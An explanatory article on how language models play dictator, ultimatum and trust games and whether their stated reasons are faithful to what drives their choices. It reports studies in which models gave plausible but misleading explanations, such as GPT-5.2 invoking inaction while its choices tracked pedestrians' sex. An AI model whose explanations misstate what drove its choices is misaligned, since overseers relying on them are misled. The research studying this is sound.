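# The reasons language models give for their choices in economic games, and whether those reasons explain the choices

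## The three games and the ways a model explains its choice

Economic games are short experiments in which people make a decision about money under fixed rules. Economists have used them since the 1980s to measure generosity, bargaining and trust, and researchers now give the same games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model answers with an amount and, unless the prompt forbids it, usually adds an explanation. For example, the explanation may be that an equal split is fair, that people in experiments tend to offer this much, or that a lower offer would risk a refusal. A stated reason is any such consideration that the model's text gives in support of its choice. It may have led to the amount, or it may only justify an amount the model would have given anyway.

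The dictator, ultimatum and trust games recur throughout this research. Each involves two players and a sum of money, and they differ mainly in what the second player can do.

### The dictator game

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. A dictator who gives away $30 out of $100 keeps $70. Because the recipient cannot respond, a dictator who cares only about money gives nothing. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) point out in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* that standard economic theory predicts the same.

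Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 616 experimental treatments found that dictators gave away 28.35% of the sum on average, according to *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*. About 64% gave something. *The effect of conversation on altruism* notes that gifts cluster at zero and at one half, so the average does not describe a typical player well.

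One explanation is that falling short of a social norm has a psychological cost. In the formula that Niszczota and Antoniou use, a player whose contribution c is below the norm c* has a utility of

x − γ(c* − c)²

where x is the player's own money and γ (gamma) measures how much the norm matters to that player. At or above the norm the cost disappears. For a $100 dictator game with an equal split as the norm, the best gift works out at 50 − 1/(2γ) dollars, or at zero where that figure is negative. A dictator with a γ of 0.01 gives nothing, one with 0.023 gives about $28, and one with 0.5 gives $49. No value of γ leads to a gift above half.

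### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the proposer offers $40 out of $100 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $60 and the responder gets $40. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any amount above zero, so a proposer who expects this and also cares only about money offers the smallest amount possible, which is $1 if the game uses whole dollars.

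People play differently in both roles. Most proposers offer 40 to 50% of the sum, and responders tend to reject offers below 30%, according to *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40%, with 16% of offers rejected. Proposers offered a smaller share when the sum was larger.

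The responder's veto makes an offer harder to interpret than a gift. A dictator who gives away $40 gets nothing in return, but a proposer who offers $40 may be trying to avoid a rejection. A generous offer can therefore come from someone who wants only to make money.

### The trust game

In the trust game, a sender passes on part of an endowment, the experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the receiver decides how much to return. Suppose the sender has $10 and passes on $5. The receiver gets $15 and returns $6, which leaves the sender with $11 and the receiver with $9. In some versions the receiver also starts with $10, which changes how much they would have to return for both players to end up with the same amount.

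A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing. A sender who also cares only about money and foresees this keeps all $10, even though sending it would have turned it into $30. *Neuromarketing and consumer neuroscience* attributes this prediction to classic game theory and reports that real players sent $5.16 on average.

Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. As a human baseline for language models, Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, uses senders who pass on about 50% of their money and receivers who return about 37% of the tripled amount. At those rates a sender gets back roughly $1.11 for each dollar sent, so sending money is barely profitable. Some of what senders pass on is probably a gift. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024),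 in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, cite a human experiment in which people sent $6.00 out of $10 in the trust game and still sent $3.60 when the receiver could not return anything.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces both an offer of $50 and a paragraph about fairness.

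The same model can give different answers to the same question because it draws each token at random. Suppose a model has begun a sentence with "I offer $", and the next token has an 80% chance of being 50, a 15% chance of being 40 and a 5% chance of being 30. A researcher who asks the question a hundred times, in a fresh conversation each time, will see about eighty offers of $50, fifteen of $40 and five of $30.

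A setting called temperature widens or narrows the spread. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5, the probability of the $50 offer in the example rises from 80% to 96%, and at 2 it falls to 59%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

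In practice, a model's answers can vary very little. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) had models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When Google's Gemma 4 reasoned before answering, it chose the same action in all 40 replies for 65 of the 72 versions of the prompt. A single answer is still weak evidence of what a model tends to do, because the reader cannot tell whether the model gives that answer 80% of the time or 5%. Researchers therefore repeat the question, and often reword it too. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) used ten wordings of the dictator game and ran each ten times per condition.

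Sampling also affects explanations. If the model samples 40, that number becomes part of the text, and whatever the model writes next continues from an offer of $40. On the next run it may sample 50 and then explain an offer of $50. Part of the difference between the two offers is due to chance, and appeals to fairness or evidence can't explain that part.

### Where the explanation stands in relation to the choice

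Some prompts ask only for a number. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, gave models all three games and, in one condition, ended the prompt with "Reply with ONLY the final answer for this decision". Such answers state no reason, but they provide a baseline called the default split, which is the division a model gives when the prompt asks for a number alone, with no persona and no reasoning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to divide $100 and reply with only an integer. It gave away 46.4% on average, far above the human 28%. Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models with no limit on answer length and also found that most of them centred on an equal split.

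A model that shows only a number may still have written out its reasoning. Many current models are trained to reason at length before they reply, and the user may see little of that text. Foster notes that the providers of Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash return summaries of the reasoning and withhold the full version.

Other prompts ask for the choice first and the explanation second. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) includes such a prompt for a question-answering task: the model must fill in a field named "answer" and then a field named "explanation". The result is an after-the-fact explanation, one that the model writes once its choice is already on the page. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the name predict-then-explain for this order and writes it as two draws. With x for the question, y for the choice and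 z for the explanation, the model draws

y from p(y | x), and then z from p(z | x, y).

The vertical bar means "given". The choice depends on the question alone, and the explanation depends on the question and the choice.

The remaining possibility is written reasoning that ends in a choice, or explain-then-predict. The two draws change places:

z from p(z | x), and then y from p(y | x, z).

Dong and colleagues got the reasoning before the answer by replacing the last lines of their prompt, without changing the rules of the game. The new lines told the model to think step by step and put the answer alone on the final line. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write out its beliefs, desires and intentions in the trust game before it named an amount. Playing one persona, GPT-4 wrote that it had faith in the goodness of humanity and sent all $10. Playing another, it wrote that it knew nothing about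 the other player and sent $5.

The order matters because each token depends only on the text before it, so an explanation written after the choice cannot have caused it. If a model writes "$50" and then a sentence about fairness, deleting the sentence would not change the $50. The sentence may still be accurate, since the same model produced both from the same question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a prompt designed to make a model reason in structured steps stopped helping when other instructions required the conclusion first.

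Reasoning that comes before the choice is part of the input from which the model computes the amount, so it can affect the amount, but it may not. A model may write three paragraphs of reasoning and then offer the same $50 it would have offered without them.

The layout of a prompt also does not fully determine whether the choice or the reasons come first. A model can begin its written reasoning by remarking that an even split seems right, and the sentences that follow are then much like an explanation written after the choice. In open-ended replies like those Einwiller and colleagues collected, the amount can come at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

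Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, compared the three formats directly, but in a survey rather than a game. They gave three mid-sized open models a description of a resident and asked how that resident would respond to affordable housing near home. Each model answered matched questions with only a choice, with a choice followed by a brief explanation, and with a brief explanation followed by a choice. Each figure in the table is the share of 360 comparisons in which the answer agreed with the choice-only answer.

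| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

Agreement is lower in the right-hand column for every model, by 17 points for Qwen, 9 for Phi-4 and 34 for Gemma. This is expected, because an explanation can affect the choice only if it is written first. Agreement in the left-hand column is still below 100%. Chance accounts for some of the disagreement, since each answer was a separate run, and adding a request for an explanation to the prompt may also have affected the choice. Even when the choice came first, about a fifth of Phi-4's answers differed from its choice-only answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the content of the reasons changed the answers or whether any extra text before the choice would have done so.

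### One offer, three justifications

Suppose a model is the proposer in an ultimatum game over $100 and offers $50. The justifications below are invented examples, not output from any model.

- Fairness: "Neither of us did anything to earn this money, so we should each get half."
- Experimental findings: "Proposers in experiments usually offer between 40 and 50 percent, so I offer $50."
- Expected payoff: "An offer of $40 has perhaps a 75 percent chance of acceptance, which makes it worth $45 to me on average. An offer of $50 is almost certain to be accepted, so it is worth close to $50."

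Each is a sensible reason for offering $50, but someone who saw only the offer could not tell which reason led to it, or whether any did. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the game, for instance by removing the responder's right to refuse.

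## What it takes for a stated reason to be the real one

A reason can make sense of a choice without having played any part in it. Philosophers have terms for this difference in human action, and psychologists have tested how often people are wrong about their own reasons.

### Reasons that justify and reasons that move

Alvarez and Way's *Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In their example, a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it. A corrupt finance minister may introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Reducing obesity is still a good reason for the tax, but it isn't why she introduced it.

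A person can also have a reason, in the sense of knowing and accepting it, without acting on it. Alvarez and Way describe someone who vacuums early in the morning, knowing that she won't have time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may act on both considerations or on only one. If she vacuums only to annoy the neighbour but says she did it because of her busy day, she is citing a reason she had but didn't act on.

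Donald Davidson built an argument on cases like this in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* summarises his point that people have many reasons for doing what they did, but only one of them is the reason they did it. Davidson held that the difference must be causal. Notes from the University of Notre Dame, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, explain that a reason in his account consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind, which together cause the action. For a human proposer, these might be a wish to avoid ending up with nothing and a belief that offering $50 does that.

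Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, does not accept this picture. She argues that Davidson's answer has caused confusion about the agent's own reasons, and she explains an action by the considerations that the agent took to settle the question of what to do. The two accounts share the point that matters for economic games, which is that a consideration isn't the agent's reason just because it was good and the agent was aware of it.

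A real reason can also be a bad one. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, even though she has been faithful and nothing favours killing her. A language model can make a similar mistake. If it wrongly treats the recipient in a dictator game as able to refuse the money, it may give away $50 "to avoid a rejection". That may be the real reason for its choice even though it misstates the rules.

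Experiments on stated reasons don't have to settle whether a language model has wishes or beliefs. They need only the causal part of Davidson's idea, that a consideration is the real reason for the amount a model chooses to the extent that the amount depended on it.

### How well people report their own reasons

People often give reasons that aren't the real ones without noticing. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the experimenters asked directly.

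Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually can't observe what caused their judgments and instead rely on common assumptions about what would cause them. As evidence, they reported that observers who had only read a description of an experiment guessed much the same causes as the participants did. A participant's account is therefore correct only when the common assumption behind it is correct.

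*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports a more striking case, now known as choice blindness. The experimenters showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps. In the rest they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that cannot have produced their original choice because they appeared only in the photograph they had turned down.

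Later papers limit what can be concluded from these results. *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (Smith and Miller, 1978) objects that experimenters find such influences by comparing groups of people, while each participant sees only one condition and has nothing to compare it with. *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) questions whether position was the immediate cause in the stocking experiment. Shoppers may have looked from left to right and tended to favour the latest of several equally good pairs. Position would then have affected only the order in which they looked, and a shopper who said she found the last pair best would have been reporting her judgment correctly.

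How well people report their reasons also depends on when and how they are asked. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people report their thoughts fairly well while they work on a task, and less well when someone asks them afterwards why they did something. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment and added an interview in which participants went back through the moment of choosing. Participants detected 80% of the swaps with the interview and 33% without it.

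Nisbett and Wilson's method can be applied to language models, but these percentages cannot, because models produce their explanations by a different process. Nisbett and Wilson could contradict the shoppers because they knew that the stockings were identical and could count choices at each position. Unlike them, a researcher who studies a model can give it the same game a hundred times with no memory of the earlier rounds, so the objection that each participant sees only one condition no longer applies.

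### Four properties of an explanation

An explanation is plausible if a reader who knows the rules would accept it as a sensible consideration for a player in that game. It is consistent with the choice if that consideration alone leads to the amount the model named. It is predictive under perturbation if applying it to a changed version of the game gives the amount the model then names. It is faithful if it names the factors that produced the choice. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning, and notes that people find models' explanations convincing even though it is unclear whether those explanations are accurate.

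Any of the four can hold when the other three fail. In the invented cases below, a model plays proposer in an ultimatum game over $100, then plays again in a version where the responder can't reject the offer.

| Only property that holds | Offer | Stated reason | What produced the offer | Amount without the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | $30 | "Neither of us earned this, so half each is fair." | A worked example in the prompt that used $30 | $30 |
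| Consistent | $50 | "The rules oblige me to give at least half." | The risk of a rejection | $0 |
| Predictive | $50 | "Nobody else is playing, so I keep everything." | The risk of a rejection | $0 |
| Faithful | $40 | "$40 came first in the list of amounts." | The order of the list | $10, in a prompt with no list |

The appeal to fairness in the top row is reasonable but would lead to $50, not $30. The obligation to give half, cited in the next row, would explain an offer of $50, but the rules contain no such obligation. The claim that nobody else is playing is absurd and contradicts the offer, yet a reader who relied on it would correctly expect the model to keep everything in the second game. The remark about the list is true, but being first on a list is not a good reason to choose $40, and the remark doesn't help a reader predict the model's choice once the list is gone.

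The common worry about a model's explanation is post hoc rationalization, where the explanation fits the choice but names factors that did not produce it. Careful reading will not expose such an explanation, because it is consistent and usually plausible. Researchers want to establish faithfulness, but they have no direct record of a model's reasons to compare an explanation with. Many of their tests look for specific failures, such as errors in the reasoning or a hint in the prompt that the explanation leaves out. Another approach is to test whether the explanation is predictive.

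### Measuring what an explanation is worth

The standard test of prediction measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question. The observer may be a person or another language model. It sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed one. Then it guesses again with the explanation in view. The researcher puts the changed question to the model and counts the correct guesses in each condition:

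gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The guess without the explanation is essential. An observer who knows that a model offered $50 in one game may guess $50 in the next and be right, with no help from the explanation. Earlier tests often recorded only the accuracy with explanations, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out. They also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

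normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer's accuracy rises from 80% to 86% with the explanations, the gain is 6 points and the normalized gain is 30%, because the observer makes 30% fewer errors. The normalized gain is 100% if the observer predicts every answer correctly with the explanations, and negative if the explanations make the predictions worse.

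The same comparison works for a single case. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) calls a piece of written reasoning actively helpful if the observer is right with it and wrong without it, and actively harmful if the reverse is true. There can be an average gain even when many cases are harmful, as long as more are helpful.

### Removing the responder's veto

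The veto-removal test applies this idea to the $50 offer. The researcher changes one rule, so that the responder must accept whatever the proposer gives, and keeps the sum, the players and as much of the wording as possible. This turns the ultimatum game into a dictator game.

A proposer who cares only about money could offer $50 because the responder might reject a lower offer. The average payoffs below use invented chances of acceptance.

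| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Average payoff with the veto | Payoff without the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | $0 | $100 |
| $30 | 50% | $35 | $70 |
| $40 | 75% | $45 | $60 |
| $50 | 99% | $49.50 | $50 |
| $60 | 100% | $40 | $40 |

Offering $50 earns the most when the other player can veto the split. Without the veto, giving nothing earns the most, so a model that offers $50 only because of the risk of rejection should give much less. The argument that the money should be split equally because neither player earned it doesn't depend on the veto, so it still supports giving $50.

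Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general notation for this. Let g be the change to the question and f(x) the model's answer to question x. If the model appeals to equality, the change should make no difference, so f(g(x)) = f(x). If it appeals to the risk of rejection, f(g(x)) should be lower than f(x). Pres and colleagues propose scoring models on whether such relations hold between a model's description of its behaviour and the behaviour itself.

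A partial drop in giving from the ultimatum game to the dictator game suggests mixed reasons. For example, a player might put some weight on an equal split, with a γ of 0.023 in the formula for the psychological cost of falling short of a norm. With the acceptance chances above, this player's best listed offer in the ultimatum game is still $50, but in the dictator game the player gives about $28. An explanation that cites only fairness would account for about $28 of the $50 and omit the reason for the other $22. People's average offers also drop, from about 40% in the ultimatum game to 28% in the dictator game, so a human proposer who mentions only fairness is probably leaving something out too.

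The gain measures how good a set of explanations is as a whole. Imagine 100 offers of $50, 50 explained by the risk of rejection and 50 by equality. When the researcher removes the veto, the amount falls in 40 of the risk cases and stays the same in 35 of the equality cases. An observer who sees only the $50 offers can do no better than guess "lower" every time, which is right in 55 cases. An observer who uses the explanations, guessing "lower" for risk and "same" for equality, is right in 75. The gain is 20 points, and the normalized gain is 20/45, or 44%.

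A model might give $50 in both games whatever it writes. All 50 appeals to equality would then pass the test, although they had nothing to do with the amount. This is realistic, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave away nearly half even when the prompt asked for a number alone. A stable amount is therefore weaker evidence that equality was the real reason than a falling amount is that the risk of rejection was. A proper test of the appeal to equality has to change what equality requires, for example by adding to the prompt that the recipient already holds $40. The two players would then have $140 between them, so equal totals would require a gift of $30. A model that still gives $50 is either following a habit or using an idea of equality that doesn't count total holdings, and its explanation ought to make clear which.

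The two games in the test should run in separate conversations. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) warn in *Alignment Revisited* that a model asked related questions in one chat often keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. Each game also needs many runs. Explanations vary by chance, as amounts do, so a single mismatch does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

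### What the tests have found

The most favourable results come from Mayne and colleagues. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave a company. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair came from the same real dataset and differed in at most two features, so the second patient might be ten years older and have higher blood pressure. Five language models served as observers. Explanations from all 18 models raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

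The gain averaged 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Of the seven datasets, these dilemmas are the most like economic games, because the model has to weigh different people's interests and tends to justify its choice with a principle.

In one dilemma with the same structure as the veto-removal test, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. That principle would have the car continue straight whatever the sex of the pedestrians. But when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Its explanation was plausible and fitted the original choice, but it was misleading, and Claude Opus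 4.5 gave a similarly misleading one for the same question. Across the ten models for which Mayne and colleagues list a rate, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations led all five observers to a wrong prediction.

Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions repeatedly and calculated how well an observer could do by always predicting each model's most common answer. This ceiling was a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, where the measured gain was 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, where the measured gain was 34.9%.

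An explanation can help predict a model's answers without being faithful to how the model reached them. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements could not draw on anything inside the original model, but they were nearly as useful for prediction. For the Qwen models, the normalized gain was 34.2% with their own explanations and 31.2% with the replacements. Across the five families, the advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Its small size also means that most of the gain came from information that another capable model could supply from the question and answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers could guess at the participants' reasons.

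Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They then changed the questions, for example by replacing a key term or turning "all" into "some". Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker observer model by about 30 points and that of a stronger one, which already predicted more answers correctly without help, by about 15. The gains were similar whether the explanation came before the answer (30.2 and 14.9 points) or after it (31.5 and 15.6). Explanations also improved the predictions of human participants, whom Hong and Roth told to guess a "robot's" answer rather than give their own.

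*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a later study by the same two researchers, found that a model's answers were much easier to predict from reasoning written before the answer than from an explanation written after it. The researchers had GPT-5-mini predict the answers of three small open models to 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4.5 points for explanations written afterward. Part of the advantage probably comes from information about the passage contained in the reasoning, since both questions in a pair concern the same text. Reasoning by Llama-3-8B raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama's own answers and still by about 18 for the other models' answers. It would be risky to conclude from this that reasoning written before an offer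 in an economic game is more faithful than an explanation written after it.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) found no benefit. The study collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary prompts and used an AI agent to find its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With the original prompt, it always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. It picked the show in 30 of 30 replies when the show was first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it was last. Popularity was a plausible reason, but position mattered far more, as it had with the stockings.

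Karvonen and colleagues then asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to explain such behaviour. Five observer models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, had to judge whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by at most 15. Explanations from the untrained models did not help any of the observers make these judgements.

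The researchers also trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations that the agent had backed with experiments. The trained models' explanations confidently named specific edits but were often wrong, and they helped the weakest observers while misleading the strongest. A strong observer that relied on them did worse than it would have from the transcript alone, while a weak observer had less accuracy to lose. The gain therefore depends partly on the observer, and a study that uses only weak observers can make explanations look better than they are.

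Training has worked better for narrow problems. Hase and Potts rewarded models when an observer could use their written reasoning to predict their answers to changed questions. The observer's score rose by 35 points when the change removed a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by 2 points when the changes were more general. A model can apparently learn to report one kind of influence without becoming much better at explaining its answers in general.

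Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. Patient records have a few clearly labelled features, while ordinary prompts are long and contain many possible causes. Economic games also have a few clearly labelled features, so we might expect some gain. But the reasons models give in games are usually moral or strategic, and the gain for moral dilemmas was only 6%, so any gain for games may be small.

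### Endorsing a value and acting on it

A stated reason concerns one choice, which makes it different from endorsing a value in general, such as by agreeing that people should divide money fairly. The two are easy to confuse because both may use the word "fair". A model that endorses equality may still offer $50 because the other player can veto the offer. Another model may rank equality below honesty and loyalty but still give $50 because an equal split seemed right in this game, where honesty and loyalty were not at stake.

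Gu and colleagues define a gap between the two as a change in the dominant principle. They ask a general question in ten wordings and record P(A), the share of answers that favour principle A over a rival. Then they pose concrete scenarios with two options and record P(A | context), the share of choices that fit A. A deviation occurs if one principle wins in the general answers and the other wins in the choices. Its size is

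D = |P(A | context) − P(A)|

For questions about equality and fairness, D averaged 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For questions about reciprocity, it averaged 0.62 and 0.29. Some of this may come from mismatched questions. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, and in the matching scenario the model chooses a partner as "Peter". The model's answer to the general question is a belief about what people do, not a value it endorses, so it can choose differently as "Peter" without contradicting that answer.

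The measured gap also depends on which answers the researcher allows. In *Mind the Gap* (January 2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues compared 24 models' endorsed values with their choices. They had each model choose between pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, and ranked the values by how often each won. They then built a second ranking from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas and compared the two using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

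When models had to pick a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely across models. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose for most models, and for Llama 3.1 405B it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed the same answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. So many answers were now neutral that few choices remained to build a ranking from.

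So the same Llama model could appear to ignore its values or to follow them fairly closely, depending on whether it could decline to compare them. Economic games usually force a choice because the model has to name an amount. A survey that forces the model to rank fairness against self-interest may record a preference too weak to affect its offer, and the mismatch would look like inconsistency.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own ranking of values in its instructions before the dilemmas. The correlation rose slightly for a few small models but fell for many others, and it fell consistently for the Claude models.

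## Appeals to fairness and reciprocity

When a model gives away $50 out of $100 "because it is fair", a reader can't predict from that reason what it would do in a different game. People use the word "fair" for several rules, and most of those rules allow or require giving $50 in an ordinary dictator game.

### What "fair" can mean

Five rules matter for the three games:

- Equal shares: each player gets half of the pot.
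- Equal payoffs: both players end up with the same amount of money.
- Largest total: the players together end up with as much money as possible.
- Dislike of inequality: a player wants money but also minds having more or less than the other player.
- Reciprocity: a player returns a kindness.

The usual formula for a dislike of inequality comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999. A player with payoff π₁, whose partner has payoff π₂, has a utility of

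U = π₁ − α max(π₂ − π₁, 0) − β max(π₁ − π₂, 0)

The first max term is the amount by which the player is behind, and the second is the amount by which the player is ahead. Each is zero when it doesn't apply. α (alpha) measures how much the player minds having less than the partner, and β (beta) measures how much the player minds having more. A dictator with a β of 0.6 who keeps $70 and gives $30 has a utility of 70 − 0.6 × 40 = 46, so this dictator prefers an equal split, which gives 50.

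The α term explains why a responder might reject money in the ultimatum game. Accepting s dollars out of $100 gives a utility of s − α(100 − 2s) if s is below 50, and rejecting gives zero. The responder therefore rejects any offer below 100α/(1 + 2α) dollars, which is $30 when α is 0.75.

A responder who rejects a low offer as "unfair" may object only to getting less than the proposer. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) add moral concerns to a model of players' preferences and show that these concerns never lead a player to reject a positive offer unless the player also dislikes having less than the other. Using data from an earlier experiment, they find that some people who reject low offers give a substantial share in the dictator game, while others give nothing. A player who calls a low offer unfair may therefore still keep everything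 when deciding how to divide the money.

### Multiplying the gift

The experimenter can tell the rules apart by multiplying the dictator's gift by m. The dictator has $100, gives up x and keeps 100 − x, and the recipient gets mx. A gift of $10 brings the recipient $40 if m is 4, and $2.50 if m is 0.25.

A dictator who gives x dollars keeps 100 − x, and the recipient gets mx. These payoffs are equal when x = 100/(1 + m), so the dictator must give $20 when m is 4, leaving both players with $80, and $80 when m is 0.25, leaving both with $20. The players' total, 100 + (m − 1)x, grows with the gift when m is above 1 and shrinks when m is below 1, so a dictator who wants the largest total gives $100 when m is 4 and nothing when m is 0.25. A dictator who halves the pot out of habit gives $50 both times, and the recipient gets $200 when m is 4 and $12.50 when m is 0.25.

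While a dictator with Fehr-Schmidt preferences is ahead, each dollar given costs the dictator $1 and narrows the gap by 1 + m dollars, so giving is worthwhile if β(1 + m) is greater than 1. Once the payoffs are equal, giving another dollar would cost money and put the dictator behind. The dictator therefore gives either the equal-payoff amount or nothing. For the dictator to give, β must exceed 0.2 when m is 4, 0.5 when m is 1, and 0.8 when m is 0.25.

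| Rule | Gift when m = 0.25 | Gift when m = 1 | Gift when m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the pot, or a habit of halving | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Equal payoffs | $80 | $50 | $20 |
| Largest total | $0 | any amount | $100 |
| Dislike of inequality, β = 0.6 | $0 | $50 | $20 |
| Money only | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The middle column is the ordinary dictator game, where a gift of $50 fits every rule except caring only about one's own money. Both of the other columns are needed because a selfish dictator and one who wants the largest total give the same amount when m is 0.25. Reciprocity isn't in the table because the recipient hasn't done anything that the dictator could reciprocate.

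People follow different rules. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes an experiment by Andreoni and Miller in which giving the recipient one dollar cost the dictator between $0.25 and $3. Of the dictators, 22.7% were perfectly selfish, 14.2% equalized the payoffs, and 6.2% gave only when the recipient gained more than the dictator lost. The remaining 57% did not fit any of these patterns exactly.

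### How models respond to a multiplier

Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, ran this kind of test on two OpenAI models. Earlier researchers had found that ChatGPT-3.5 tended to give away half its money and had interpreted this as fairness. Dodivers and Rafai repeated the experiment with different multipliers and concluded that ChatGPT-3.5 was choosing a focal point, an answer that stands out whatever the payoffs are, rather than expressing fairness.

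GPT-4o's decisions fitted altruism better than a dislike of inequality. A simple altruist values some fraction of the other player's payoff, so they have more reason to give when the multiplier is higher. A player who wants equal payoffs gives less as the multiplier rises, because a smaller gift is enough. If GPT-4o explained a gift by saying that both players should end up with the same amount, an observer who relied on that explanation would wrongly expect it to give less at higher multipliers. Zhang and colleagues also used multipliers of 0.25 and 4 to test whether changing Llama's internal activity changes its gifts.

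*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) reports a compatible result for GPT-4o from two-option dictator games, some of which involved a choice between a more equal split and a larger total. Each model played each game 100 times. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to favour the larger total, and Llama 3 70B was more selfish.

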